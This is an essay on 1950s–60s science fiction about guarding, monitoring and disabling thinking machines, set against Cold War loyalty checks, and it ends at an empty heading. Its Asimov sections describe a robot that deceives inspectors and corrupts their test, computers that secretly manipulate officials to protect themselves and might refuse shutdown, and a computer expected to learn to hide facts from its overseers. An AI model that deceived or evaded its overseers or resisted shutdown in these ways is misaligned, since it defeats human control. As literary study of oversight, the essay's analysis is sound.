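# Watched computers, machine security and the punishment of AI in the science fiction of the 1950s and 1960s

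## Computers, secrecy and loyalty checks when these stories were written

In the 1950s and 1960s some science-fiction writers, most of them American, wrote stories about keeping watch over a "thinking machine", the period's loose name for any computer or robot that reasons, conscious or not. In some of these stories technicians inspect a robot that may have broken its rules. In others security officers guard a government computer, or use it to spy on everybody else. Several end with somebody switching the machine off. Magazines had been printing such stories for nearly two decades when the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) introduced the example most people remember, the ship's computer HAL 9000. Writers could assume their readers knew from the newspapers that a few enormous computers existed, many of them built for the military, and that the American government was investigating its own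 employees.

### The machines readers had heard of

ENIAC, which engineers at the University of Pennsylvania built for the Army, introduced most Americans to the idea of a computer. According to *ENIAC* (Martin, 1995), a study of the press coverage, work began in June 1943 under the secret name Project PX. The finished machine weighed 30 tons, covered 1,500 square feet, held more than 17,000 vacuum tubes and cost about $500,000. It came too late for the war. In November 1945, before the public knew that the machine existed, it ran its first job, a calculation that tested a proposed design for the hydrogen bomb and exposed several flaws in it.

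The War Department unveiled the ENIAC computer in February 1946. Arthur Burks, the mathematician who ran the demonstration, pressed a button and ENIAC added 5,000 numbers in one second. It then calculated the path of an artillery shell in 20 seconds. The shell would have taken 30 seconds to land, and a person with a desk calculator would have needed about three days to do the calculation. Time called ENIAC the "latest and greatest mechanical brain". Headline writers elsewhere called it a "wizard" or a "mathematical Frankenstein", and photographs showed small human figures inside a room full of wires and switches. Douglas Hartree, a British physicist who had tested ENIAC, wrote to the London *Times* to complain about the phrase "electronic brain", but newspapers went on using it.

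Martin claims that these headlines shaped how people saw computers for decades. Her evidence is 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles from 1946 and 1947, and she mostly analysed only the headlines. These are good evidence of what editors printed, but rather weak evidence of what readers came to believe. A Penn State article offers some support for her claim. It describes the work of a researcher named Yood, who argues that the "mechanical brain" metaphor helped people make sense of computers but also made them anxious about their jobs. Business-machine companies were worried enough to run a publicity campaign against the idea, which included testimony before Congress.

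Television gave a mass audience one of its first views of people using a computer on election night in November 1952, when CBS used UNIVAC, the first American computer on general commercial sale, to forecast the presidential result. Opinion polls had pointed to a close race, but with only a small part of the vote in, UNIVAC's program predicted 438 electoral votes for Eisenhower and 93 for Stevenson. The people running it did not believe the figure, so they held it back and adjusted the program until its forecast was closer to the polls. The final count was 442 to 89, and a spokesman for the manufacturer had to admit on air what they had done.

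The third famous system was SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), the Air Force's network for defending North America against bombers. Radar stations sent reports to windowless concrete blockhouses, where a computer calculated the tracks of approaching aircraft and helped officers direct fighters towards them. The first blockhouse began operating in New Jersey in 1958. IBM built the computers in pairs, so that one could take over if the other failed.

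It is therefore fair to describe the computers that readers knew about around 1953 as few, huge, government-owned and often secret. That description fits 1962 much less well. The *Annual Pictorial Issue* (1962) of *Computers and Automation*, a trade monthly, included a census of 11,887 installed machines, and an advertisement in the same issue offered a small one for $48,000. Fiction was slower to change. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Computers* entry, writers who became aware of computers through ENIAC mostly failed to foresee that the machines would shrink. The entry cites a John Wyndham book with packs of punched cards in the year 2044. Franklin's *Computers in Fiction* (2000) describes two images from these decades that fitted together awkwardly: a robot with a complete intelligence inside a skull-sized head, and a colossal fixed installation of panels and vacuum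 tubes, often running a whole society from one place. EPICAC XIV, in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* (1952), is an example of the second.

The difference matters a good deal to anyone guarding the machine. A robot moves among people, and its keepers may have to pick it out from others that look the same, whereas an installation the size of a building has a fixed address, a staff and a locked door, so whoever decides who can enter controls the machine.

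### Loyalty boards and clearances

In March 1947 President Truman ordered a loyalty check on every civilian employee of the executive branch and every applicant. Investigators searched FBI files and other records for each name. If they found something damaging, they looked further. A loyalty board in the person's department could recommend dismissal if it saw reasonable grounds for thinking the person disloyal. Truman lowered the standard in 1951 to a reasonable doubt about loyalty. In April 1953 President Eisenhower replaced the scheme with a broader one, which required a person's employment to be clearly consistent with national security. Heavy drinking and any secret that a blackmailer might use now counted against an employee. Separate programmes covered atomic energy and the staff of defence contractors.

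Dorothy Bailey, for example, lost her job at the United States Employment Service on the word of informants whose names neither she nor the members of the loyalty board ever learned. In 1950 a federal appeals court upheld her dismissal. The judges reasoned that dismissal was not a punishment, so she had no claim to the safeguards of a criminal trial. They struck down an order barring her from federal jobs for three years, because they did consider that a punishment. The Supreme Court split four to four in 1951, which let the decision stand.

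The judges' distinction comes up repeatedly in the fiction. Punishment, in the ordinary sense, is a burden imposed on a wrongdoer because of the wrong. Incapacitation makes a person or a machine unable to do further harm, and it requires only a prediction, not a finding of guilt. When characters disconnect a dangerous computer, it is often hard to tell whether they think they are punishing it or incapacitating it.

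The period is popularly named after Joseph McCarthy, a senator from Wisconsin, but the loyalty programme was almost three years old when he first claimed, in February 1950, to have a list of Communists in the State Department. In the autumn of 1953 he turned to the Army's Signal Corps laboratories at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey, which worked on radar and electronics. The Army suspended dozens of civilian employees there, but the inquiry found no spies. The following year the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. A review board had found him loyal but advised against clearing him. The Senate condemned McCarthy's conduct in December 1954 and his influence collapsed, but the clearance system stayed in place.

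This meant that the people who looked after a military computer were themselves under investigation. Internal security, the staff or agency that looked for disloyalty, sabotage and leaks within an organisation, worried that the machine might go wrong by itself or that an insider, someone with authorised access, might turn it against its owners. A technician who knew the machine well enough to notice a fault could also cause one.

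Scientists had their own reasons to find all this uncomfortable. According to an essay in Johns Hopkins Magazine (1977), American researchers after the war were caught in a contradiction, because "big science" was growing on the model of the large corporation and replacing the independence of small laboratories with conformity and a mild kind of collectivism. The essay describes the science fiction of the time as a generalised version of their response. This interpretation would be hard to test, but it suggests why stories about offices, files and clearances found an audience among people who worked with machines.

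### The magazines, and the Three Laws

Many of these people read *Astounding Science Fiction*. John W. Campbell edited it from the late 1930s until his death in 1971 (he renamed it *Analog* in 1960) and wanted stories in which a technical problem has a reasoned solution. In March 1944 he printed "Deadline" by Cleve Cartmill, which described a uranium bomb in enough detail that Army counter-intelligence sent an agent to his office to find out who had leaked the information. Nobody had, because Cartmill and Campbell had worked from published physics. *Galaxy*, which H. L. Gold launched in 1950, leaned towards satire and stories about how an invention would change ordinary life. In 1953 *Astounding* published Poul Anderson's "Sam Hall", about a computer that serves a police state, and *Galaxy* published Robert Sheckley's "Watchbird", about machines that prevent murder.

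Writers for these magazines had two older models for stories about machines that turn on people. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a country destroys its machinery after a philosopher argues that machines will evolve, become conscious and enslave their makers. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot" for artificial workers, made of organic material rather than metal, who rebel and exterminate humanity. The early pulp magazines also published stories about artificial brains that went mad. But Campbell, before he became an editor, wrote about a kindly machine in "The Machine" (1935), which leaves the human race for its own good because people have come to depend on it too much.

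Isaac Asimov broke with the pattern of rebellion by giving his fictional robots built-in rules, which he first set out in full in "Runaround" (*Astounding*, March 1942). These are the Three Laws of Robotics:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, except where they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, except where this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

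The order of the Laws is the important part, because it means a robot will let someone destroy it if told to but will refuse a command to hurt a person. Other writers adopted the Laws so widely that in 1954 the anthologist Groff Conklin credited them with strengthening the idea of the robot as a servant that does not rebel. The Laws also changed the human keeper's job. Once the safeguard is inside the machine, nobody needs to stand over it with an axe, but someone has to check whether the safeguard is still there and how the robot interprets it.

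### Who watches whom

This fiction includes monitoring, which means observing what a machine does or what people tell it to notice when it goes wrong. Machines may also watch people or other machines.

Arthur C. Clarke's "The Pacifist" (1957) has a comic, harmless version of a machine that watches people. The designer of a military computer called Karl begins to think about what his work is for, and secretly builds in a circuit that examines every problem before Karl solves it. Karl answers questions in pure mathematics but replies to military questions with insults. Michael Shaara's "2066: Election Day" (1956) is more serious. In it, a computer tests everyone who wants to be president and picks the best qualified. Its builders have protected it against tampering from inside, but a few men who know exactly how it works also know how to fool it, and so they choose the president.

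In Robert Sherman's "Problem for Emmy" (1952), by contrast, the staff of a great calculating machine are in awe of it until one day, without instructions, it starts to do simple sums and then types "Who am I?" over and over. They watch Emmy only by reading the printout, and they had not been looking for what they find there.

Machines that check other machines were more common in engineering than in stories. In an advertisement in the same December 1962 issue of *Computers and Automation*, Robert M. Beck, head of engineering at Scientific Data Systems, said that a paper-tape punch failed a million times as often as a computer. He concluded that the computer should do the checking. His company's machines monitored every incoming signal, rejected errors and requested the data again. This scheme works because the computer is so much more reliable than the punch. It is no guide to cases where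 the checking machine is as likely to fail as the machine it checks.

### How common such stories were

*Fictional Computers and Their Themes* (Ascher, 1962), the best survey from the time, appeared in the same issue. Marcia Ascher, who taught mathematics and physics at Ithaca College, sorted computer stories by theme. She began with the fear that machines will become conscious and dominate their makers, and concluded that this "no longer seems to be a major theme". She thought this was partly because she had left out robots, and a computer that cannot move about is less able to rebel. She also quoted the novelist Kingsley Amis, who had noticed a certain complacency in science fiction about whether people could keep their creations under physical control.

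Human responsibility came up far more often in the stories she read. People in them have to decide what a computer is for and instruct it carefully, because it will do exactly what they tell it. In Anton Lee Baker's "They've Been Working on . . ." (1958), somebody leaves a small detail out of a railway's scheduling program, and the traffic falls into confusion. In Walter M. Miller's "Dumb Waiter" (1952), the system that runs a city's routine tasks obstructs the inhabitants when they try to return three years after an evacuation. In both stories the fault lies in the instructions, not in any malice on the machine's part, so punishing the computer would make no sense.

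Ascher suspected that the public was more worried about domination than the writers were. Her example was an editorial in the *Ithaca Journal* of 31 August 1961, which raised the fear that machines might take over and then reassured readers that "one can always pull out the plug". That remedy works only if, as the editorial assumed, someone notices the trouble in time, can reach the plug, and is willing to do without whatever the machine was running, such as the trains in Baker's story.

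Ascher's survey is limited evidence. She did not count anything, so her statements about majorities are impressions, and her bibliography lists only 28 works of fiction, including *Erewhon*. Eight of the 28 had appeared in *Astounding*, five in *If*, one in *Galaxy* and six in *Computers and Automation*, whose readers worked with computers and had little reason to enjoy stories about computers revolting. The bibliography omits "Watchbird" and two novels from her own period that the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction cites for human revolts against a ruling machine, Francis G. Rayer's *Tomorrow Sometimes Comes* (1951) and Philip K. Dick's *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960). The encyclopedia treats such revolts as long commonplace, so "no longer a major theme" looks too strong even for the 1950s.

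Patricia Warrick worked on a much larger scale for *The Cybernetic Imagination in Science Fiction* (1980), which grew out of her doctoral thesis. She included robots, and her sample was 225 works, mostly short stories, published between 1930 and 1977. Attebery (1981) explains in a review of the book that Warrick coded each story for 33 characteristics, used a computer to analyse them, and then grouped the stories by the kind of world they describe. "Isolated" stories are limited to one or two characters and a single problem. "Closed" stories portray static societies, usually bad ones. "Open" stories portray a world that changes as people learn more about it, where humans and machines can live together peacefully.

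Her verdict was harsher than Ascher's. The publisher's abstract, reproduced in xirdalium's blog post *cybernetic science fiction*, refers to her "condemnation of the pessimism and poor science" in much of the writing since the Second World War. Attebery was not convinced by her method. He complained that she never listed the 33 characteristics and tended to treat closed worlds as bad fiction and open ones as good, without much regard for character, style or narrative. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Warrick, Patricia S* calls the study impressively thorough, while noting that it concentrates on Asimov. Asimov praised the book warmly.

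Ascher and Warrick disagree less than they seem to, because Warrick covers later fiction. Ascher's reassuring account stops in 1962. Warrick, who complains about pessimism, continues to 1977 and so includes a run of stories from the intervening years in which computers seize power or wipe people out. Franklin says this kind of fiction flourished in the 1960s, and gives D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966) and Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) as examples.

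Neither Ascher nor Warrick measured how often fiction dealt with surveillance or penalties for machines. Ascher has no heading for either subject, and neither is among the four characteristics of Warrick's that Attebery could name. On a generous reading of Ascher's summaries, about a quarter of her 28 works involve somebody checking a computer or a computer checking people. None clearly describes the punishment of a machine. The closest is Fritz Leiber's *The Silver Eggheads* (1961), in which authors smash the "wordmills" that have been writing all the world's fiction, then discover they no longer know how to write it themselves.

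## Isaac Asimov: robots under inspection and a computer that polices crime

Asimov put the safeguard inside the machine, so his robot stories are mostly about someone trying to work out why a robot that has the Laws is behaving oddly. In *Runaround* (1942), for instance, a robot on Mercury gets stuck in a loop. An order draws it towards a dangerous selenium pool, and an unusually strong Third Law drives it away. The engineers break the loop by putting themselves in danger, which works because the First Law outranks both impulses.

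Susan Calvin, the "robopsychologist" of U.S. Robots, which builds and rents out robots, does most of this work. She uses the Laws to predict what a robot will do and investigates when it does something else. Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950) presents nine stories as her recollections. She leads or advises the inquiry in two of the three stories below. In the third, civil servants look after a giant computer called Multivac without a specialist like her.

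### Finding one altered robot among 63

"Little Lost Robot" (1947) takes place at Hyper Base, a government station in the asteroids where physicists are developing a drive for interstellar travel. Their work sometimes exposes them briefly to harmless doses of gamma rays. Whenever a man stepped into the field, the nearest ordinary robot rushed in to drag him out, and if the field was a little stronger, the radiation destroyed the robot's brain on the way. Arguing with the robots failed because a man who could safely stay for half an hour might forget and stay for an hour. Ordering them to stay out also failed, because obedience ranks below human safety. So the government had U.S. Robots build a dozen NS-2, or Nestor, robots with only half of the First Law. These robots may not harm a human being, but they don't have to protect one from other dangers.

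The government insisted on secrecy because its only defence against popular hostility to robots was that every robot had an unbreakable First Law. The company therefore left the serial numbers off all NS-2 robots and ordered the altered ones never to reveal the change to unauthorised people. One of them, Nestor 10, annoys a young physicist named Gerald Black, who swears at it and tells it to go lose itself. The robot obeys by hiding among 62 normal NS-2s on a cargo ship at the base, where the staff then count 63.

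Calvin recommends destroying all 63 as soon as she hears this. Peter Bogert, the company's mathematical director, refuses because at $30,000 each they are worth nearly two million dollars. He also thinks she is exaggerating, since the company weakened the Law without removing it and nine months have passed without trouble.

Calvin's general reason is that robots are stronger than people, and to some extent cleverer, and that any living mind resents taking orders from an inferior. Only the First Law keeps the resentment harmless. When Bogert demands an example, she describes how an altered robot could commit murder. The robot drops a heavy weight above a man, knowing that it is quick and strong enough to catch the weight in time, so letting go does not itself harm him. Once the weight is falling, gravity is doing the harm, and the robot can change its mind and not catch it.

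This is a better argument than the one about resentment. It shows that the two halves of the First Law depend on each other, because a robot with no duty to rescue can kill by combining a harmless act with a permitted omission. Roger Clarke's *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), an article in IEEE's magazine *Computer*, checks the Laws against Asimov's plots and concludes that implementing half a rule is risky and that somebody has to audit the robots.

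The robots are hard to audit. General Kallner, who commands the base, has already asked every robot whether it worked there, and all 63 have said no. Calvin interviews them for five hours, asking the same questions in the same bland manner and secretly recording the answers. Bogert charts their choice of words and the length of their pauses and finds nothing outside the normal range. He would like a computer to analyse the recordings, but they dare not risk a leak. Calvin wants a difference that anybody can see, not finer statistics, and says that if she had only a small irregularity on a graph, she would destroy every robot to be certain.

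So she tests the First Law directly. A man sits in a chair while a weight falls towards him, and a force beam knocks it aside at the last moment. The 63 robots watch, each from its own wooden cell. A normal robot has to jump up to save the man, even after it has realised that he is in no danger, but Nestor 10 can choose whether to jump. The experimenters drop the weight ten times and all the robots jump every time, because Nestor 10 is copying the others. Bogert had hoped to catch it reacting late on the first drop, but robots act about as fast by choice as by compulsion.

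Calvin then tries to make copying impossible. She has high-voltage cables laid between the robots and the chair, and tells the robots that touching the cables will kill them. A relay will secretly cut the current, so none of them will die. Normal robots should still rush forward, because they must put a human life before their own. Nestor 10 has no duty to rescue anyone and no orders to move, so self-preservation should keep it in its seat. When the weight falls, none of the 63 robots moves.

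When she interviews the robots again, each gives the same explanation. A robot that died on the cables would never reach the man, so it would be throwing its life away, and some other human might need it later. The idea came up in conversation the night before, and none of them can remember who suggested it. Nestor 10 could not act as the normal robots were going to, so it persuaded them to stay where they were, as it planned to do. This is worse for an experimenter than an inconclusive test, because the suspect had tampered with the 62 normal robots she was using as her standard of comparison.

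She asks Kallner to house the robots separately, but he says he has no room. She again demands that he destroy all of them, this time because the normal ones have been living with an unbalanced one. Bogert, who answers to the company, and Kallner, who answers to the head of the world government, both refuse. When she threatens to make the affair public, Kallner tells her she would go to prison. At her request, Bogert has calculated a small chance that the altered robots will break down under extreme conditions, but he won't show her the calculation because he knows how she would use it. She had insisted on full control of the investigation on her first evening, but she does not have it.

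The test that finally works relies on a difference in knowledge unrelated to the First Law. NS-2 robots leave the factory knowing no "etheric physics", and the ones at Hyper Base learn it from the technicians. Bogert tells each robot in private that gamma rays will lie between it and a man in danger, that they would kill it instantly, and that it may as well stay where it is. Black then keeps the robots from talking to one another. Calvin sits in the chair herself, because she expects the sign to last only a moment. The radiation is really harmless infrared. Normal robots can detect radiation but cannot tell one kind from another, so they believe Bogert and stay seated. Nestor 10 recognises infrared, forgets that the others cannot, expects them all to leap up, and takes two steps before it realises its mistake.

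Calvin has found a robot under orders to stay lost. It comes towards her, talking about its own intelligence and the weakness of its masters, and pushes her to the ground. Black destroys the robot by flooding the room with gamma rays for five seconds. Calvin says afterwards that it was trying to attack her, but that what was left of the First Law was holding it back.

Her trap was clever, but it also depended on luck. The company had left etheric physics out of the NS-2's factory training so that nobody would wonder why robots in unrelated jobs knew the subject. It had also removed the serial numbers for secrecy, which let Nestor 10 hide among the other robots, but the gap in their training meant that its knowledge of physics could identify it. The trap also relied on Nestor 10's vanity. A less conceited robot would have remembered that the others knew less than it did and stayed in its seat.

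Kallner agrees to destroy the other altered Nestors, although Bogert had questioned them and found them, if anything, friendlier than normal. This is incapacitation, and Calvin treats it as such. She had told Black early on that there was "no question of blame", because the robot's nature made it act as it did. The 62 normal robots leave on the cargo ship. Asimov does not mention anyone examining them again, though Calvin had wanted them destroyed too.

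Susan Calvin, who inspects the robots, is not always detached and can be as unreliable as they are. In "Liar!" (1941), a mind-reading robot called Herbie tells people whatever they want to hear because it knows the truth would hurt their feelings, which it counts as harm. When Calvin finds out that it has lied to her, she repeats an insoluble dilemma to it until its mind collapses. "He deserved it," she tells the director of research. This is retribution, punishment justified because the wrongdoer deserves it, and she inflicts it on a robot that was following the First Law as well as it could.

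### Machines too complicated to check

"The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is set in 2052, when four huge computers called the Machines, one for each region, plan the world economy. They count as robots, so they have the First Law. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, asks Calvin's advice about some small errors. World Steel has produced 20,000 tons too much, the Mexican Canal is two months late, a mercury mine in Spain is producing too little, and a food plant at Tientsin has laid men off. The Machines are not supposed to make errors, and Byerley fears that war will return if people stop trusting them.

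Byerley has already ruled out several explanations, one by one. He asked Vincent Silver, Director of Research at U.S. Robots, to have the Machines checked. Silver told him that no human could do it, because mathematicians had designed a brain that helped them design a more complicated one, and had repeated this ten times, until nobody could follow the result. Byerley then gave a Machine the original data on steel, its own answer and a record of what had actually happened, and asked it to explain the difference. It replied, "The matter admits of no explanation."

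Perhaps somebody had been supplying false data. The official who ran the Northern Region assured him that a Machine rejects any figure that clashes with the rest of its data, such as an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit in Iowa. To fool it, a saboteur would have to invent a whole set of consistent facts.

The remaining explanation is disobedience, and Byerley thinks he has found a pattern. Several people involved in the mishaps belong to the Society for Humanity, an association of powerful men who dislike taking instructions from computers. These members include the engineer whose section of the canal caved in, five directors of World Steel, and the manager of an iodine plant that failed when a more efficient rival opened in the same city. Byerley concludes that they are ignoring the Machines' advice in order to discredit them. He intends to outlaw the Society, remove its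 members from responsible posts and make every applicant for an executive or technical job sign an oath of non-membership. He admits that this will restrict some civil liberties. Truman's loyalty boards had existed for three years by 1950, and American readers could hardly have missed the resemblance, though the text does not establish whether Asimov intended it.

Calvin tells Byerley that disobedience cannot explain the errors. When an executive departs from a Machine's instructions, she argues, his departure becomes part of the data for the next problem. The Machine learns how far he strays and in which direction, and slants its next answer so that he does the right thing without meaning to.

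She then reconsiders the First Law. The Machines work for everybody, so for them it must mean that they may not harm humanity, or allow humanity to come to harm. Economic disruption would harm humanity most, and it is most likely to come from the destruction of the Machines. Their first duty is therefore to protect themselves, which they do through the errors. Each mishap takes away an opponent's influence and does him as little other damage as possible. The manager of the failed iodine plant, for example, now has a less important job at the rival one.

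The inquiry began with an official watching the Machines, and it ends with the discovery that they are watching officials too. They already do what Byerley was planning to do, but more gently and without a hearing. Dorothy Bailey never learned who her accusers were, but she knew that there was a case against her, whereas the iodine manager thinks he lost to a competitor.

Calvin's reasoning also reverses the order of the Laws, which put self-preservation last. A Machine that believes humanity needs it can treat its own survival as a First Law duty, and would then have grounds to refuse an order to shut down.

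The text does not support Clarke's interpretation of the errors as deliberate mistakes that encourage people to believe robots are fallible and that humans still have a role. Calvin says the Machine keeps silent about its reasons to spare people's pride, but the errors themselves remove particular people, whom she lists. Clarke is right that Asimov was already stretching the First Law from individual people to humanity as a whole, though Asimov made this an explicit rule, the "Zeroth Law", only in 1985. A character in the novel that introduced it objects that nobody can point to humanity or see an injury to it. The same difficulty arises with the Machines. An inspector can check whether a man has a broken arm, but only the Machines can calculate what is good for humanity, and Calvin accepts that the answer might be a farming society with fewer people, or a rigid caste system.

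Calvin calls her theory a guess based on a lifetime's experience with robots, and nobody in the story tests it. A Machine that was quietly protecting humanity would refuse to explain itself, but a broken one might too. She predicts that Byerley will run into trouble at every turn if he tries to suppress the Society, which could support her theory, but the story ends before he tries. She is not neutral, since she has said that she likes robots considerably better than human beings. She also believes that Byerley was a robot passing as a man, and if so, the highest check on the Machines, supposedly human, was also a robot.

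Byerley responds, "How horrible!" Calvin answers that it may be wonderful, because serious conflicts are now avoidable and only the Machines are inevitable.

### A computer that reports a threat to itself

Multivac, the computer in Asimov's *All the Troubles of the World* (1958), fills Washington to the suburbs. It directs the economy and holds a file on each of four billion people. Every day it calculates from these files which crimes people are likely to commit, and Corrections officers step in to prevent them. At eighteen, citizens take an oath and fill in forms about their most private thoughts and deeds. In exchange, anybody may walk into a Multivac station and ask it for help. Bernard Gulliman, a politician, chairs the Central Board of Corrections for a one-year term and hopes to be the first chairman whose term passes without a murder. Ali Othman, a permanent official, and his assistant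 Rafe Leemy do the real work.

Othman and Leemy keep an item off Gulliman's list. Multivac has reported a 12.3 per cent chance that somebody will destroy it, and has named Joseph Manners, a mild man in Baltimore who is not planning anything. They put him under observation and then under house arrest, and the figure climbs to 17.3 per cent. Officers then arrest him, which is illegal because he has not done anything. They examine his mind and find no trace of a crime, but the figure reaches 22.4 per cent.

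Othman finally remembers that nobody under eighteen has a separate file. A report about Joseph Manners also covers his sixteen-year-old son, Ben. The officers at the house had orders only about the father, so they had let the boy leave.

Ben had spent that day at his brother's swearing-in, where he heard a speaker explain that Multivac helps people with their problems. He goes to the nearest station and types in a question about how to help his father. Multivac prints a long set of directions for him to take the expressway to Washington, tell the guard he is a courier for a Dr Trumbull, pass through a series of doors, and pull down a small lever when a red light comes on. Pulling the lever would burn out enough circuits to need a month of repairs. Gulliman believes the government and the economy would have collapsed during that month. The probability starts to fall once Othman orders a search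 for the boy. Officers find the record of his question and the answer, and two men catch him inside the building.

Othman works out the sequence afterwards. Ben asked for help because officers had arrested his father on Multivac's accusation. Multivac chose this family because Ben looked exactly like one of Trumbull's pages and could get past the guards. Othman does not mention that Multivac had also picked Ben, from all the applicants, for a seat at the ceremony. Asimov leaves open whether that was part of the plan.

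Othman and Leemy look in the wrong place partly because they forget the filing rule, which they know. They also assume that a threat to Multivac must come from a person, probably one with accomplices. It puzzles them that Multivac has not named any accomplices, but they do not pursue the point. Everything they know about the danger comes from Multivac itself. Each time they act and the figure rises, they take a harsher step against the same man. Othman does ask at one point whether Multivac has gone crazy, but a telephone rings and he is glad of the interruption.

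Monitoring still saves Multivac, but only just. Multivac could not stop itself from reporting that it was in growing danger, or keep its answer to Ben out of the records. Othman attributes this to inexperience. He expects Multivac to learn to hide some facts and fail to record others, and after that nobody will be able to catch it by reading its own reports. In the 1962 advertisement, a more reliable machine checked the paper-tape punch, but Othman has no such machine to check Multivac.

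Othman asks Multivac what it wants more than anything else, which nobody has asked it before, and it answers, "I want to die." He thinks that fifty years of absorbing everybody's troubles have worn it out. Nobody punishes Multivac or switches it off, because the world cannot do without it. Punishment would be pointless anyway. Deterrence relies on the threat of punishment to prevent later wrongs, and it is hard to see what anyone could threaten a machine with when it is trying to arrange its own destruction.

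The Three Laws do not appear in this story. A Multivac bound by the First Law could hardly have planned something that would wreck the economy, and the Third Law would have discouraged suicide, so a defender of the Laws can fairly say that Multivac's behaviour is not evidence against them. The story still gives a reason not to rely on experts who see only what the machine shows them.

### Can built-in rules replace monitoring?

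In a passage that Clarke quotes, Asimov described his robots as "machines designed by engineers". In "Evidence" (1946), Calvin says she would like to see a robot in high office, because the Laws would make it incapable of tyranny, corruption or prejudice. Clarke points out that the Laws protect all humans equally and give a robot's owner no special standing, whereas organisations normally design computer systems for their own benefit. He thinks that even if nobody could build the Laws into a machine, they could guide the people who design, test and maintain one.

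"Little Lost Robot" (1947) only partly supports the defenders. The trouble began when the government had half of the First Law removed without asking a psychologist, and even the remaining half slowed Nestor 10 down long enough for Black to act. But Hyper Base had already tried robots with the full Law, and they kept dragging men out of harmless radiation. The base had to choose between a Law that made robots useless for the job and a weakened one that could allow murder. Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* later raised the same objection in general terms: a robot that applied the First Law thoroughly might have to roam the world preventing harm, or obstruct its owner's plans because they involved some risk.

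The 62 normal robots are a more serious problem for the defence. Their First Law was intact, but one night's conversation changed what they would do when a man was in danger. They did not break the Law, because their reasoning was sound given what Calvin had told them about the cables. Calvin, who knew the Laws better than anybody, had predicted that they would do the opposite. She cannot safely infer from a robot's behaviour that its rules are intact if she cannot predict how a normal robot will apply them.

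Clarke traces much of the difficulty to judgement. A robot has to decide what counts as harm, which is how Herbie came to lie, and it can act only on what it knows. In *The Naked Sun* (1957), a human has one robot add a chemical to a glass of milk and another robot serve it. The person who drinks the milk dies, but neither robot has knowingly harmed anyone, and an inspector would find both working properly. A character complains that the makers have been misleading the public, because the First Law forbids only the harm that a robot knows about.

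Clarke suggests additions to the Laws. One forbids a robot to act unless the Laws govern what it does. Another forbids it to help design or build a robot without the Laws, which would matter a good deal for the Machines, which computers helped to design. He also wants a second layer of controls to audit the first. He concludes that Asimov's stories "disprove the contention that he began with", because rules cannot reliably constrain a robot's behaviour.

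That claim is too strong. Asimov needed something to go wrong in every story, and he admitted that the Laws were just ambiguous enough to keep him supplied with plots. His fiction isn't evidence of how often real rules would fail, but it can show how a rule might fail, so the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that the Laws would be sufficient by themselves.

Several specialists report that some people treat Asimov's Laws as a solution to machine ethics. Bartneck (2021), in *The Laws Of Robotics*, a podcast on human-robot interaction, remarked that journalists and policymakers often answer questions about machine ethics by saying that Asimov has already solved the problem. Singer (2009) complained in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* that the Laws seem to come up whenever people discuss robots and ethics. A Robohub article argues that the Laws are hard to interpret and that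 people should stop treating them as an adequate ethical basis. Anderson and Anderson (2011) also reject them as a foundation in *The Unacceptability of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics*. In *Robot Be Good*, they propose giving a machine general ethical principles, which artificial-intelligence techniques might help to derive, and letting it apply them case by case.

This might well produce better decisions than the Three Laws. It would not make Calvin's job easier, because a machine that weighs principles case by case is probably harder to predict than one with three fixed rules. The Machines in "The Evitable Conflict" almost work this way. They have one broad principle, the good of humanity, and nobody can check how they apply it.

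Asimov returned to the human side of the problem in "The Machine That Won the War" (1961), another story about Multivac. During a war, the computer receives poor data and has too few experienced maintenance staff. Its managers know that its results are unreliable, but each hides this from the others to protect morale and quietly adjusts the data or the processing by intuition. The executive director doesn't know about the adjustments, but he has been making the decisions himself instead of relying on Multivac's answers.

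## Poul Anderson and Algis Budrys: security officers around a machine

The chief technician in Poul Anderson's "Sam Hall" (*Astounding*, August 1953) tampers with his computer's data, as Multivac's wartime managers do, but he does it against his own government. He starts after the police arrest his relative, and within about a year the government has fallen. In May 1954, *Astounding* published Algis Budrys's "First to Serve", about a robot soldier in a laboratory full of undercover agents. Both stories appeared while the American government was investigating its own staff, and both contain as much about the investigators as about the machine.

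### A file on every citizen

"Sam Hall" is set in a future United States that lost a third world war, won a fourth and now keeps the rest of the world down by force. In the opening scene a salesman checks into a hotel and gives his card to a machine at the desk. It sends his details to Central Records, where a computer compares them with his file. He is in the town where he said he would be, so nothing happens. The file lists his religion, his blood type, every job he has held, and a loyalty rating that the authorities keep up to date. The hotel clerk's file has a confidential note that he is Jewish and must not get an important job.

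The computer, which the staff call Matilda, fills a guarded hall under the Rocky Mountains and holds about 300 million files. Stoddard, in *Rising up against universal surveillance and the imperial state*, describes the politics as a spiral in which unrest makes the rulers suspicious, they watch people more closely, and the watching causes more unrest. He also says Matilda runs on punched cards, but in the version Anderson reprinted late in life, the files are magnetic and soldiers fire lasers. Nobody had built a laser in 1953, so somebody must have updated a few details.

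Anderson explained the story's origins in a note for that late collection. In 1950 he visited MIT to see a room-sized calculator, which he believed was the most powerful in the world. He had also been reading Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1951 he cycled around Europe, where he had to fill in a form everywhere he stayed, giving his passport number, last stop and next stop. Nobody looked at the passport, so he sometimes signed as Sam Hall, the murderer in a rowdy ballad he and his friends used to sing. When he came home, Senator McCarthy was hunting subversives.

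The note makes it hard to read "Sam Hall" as a simple protest against anti-Communism. Anderson thought McCarthy had harmed many people but denied that the period was a reign of terror. He also blamed McCarthy for discrediting the fight against what Anderson considered a mortal enemy. Campbell, the editor, was a conservative too. He gave the story the cover and the first place in the issue, and cut only the coarser words of the ballad. William Howell, in *Short story reviews* (Howell and Cron, 1996), quotes Anderson as saying that people who love freedom have to ward off tyrants at home as well as abroad.

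### Inventing a rebel

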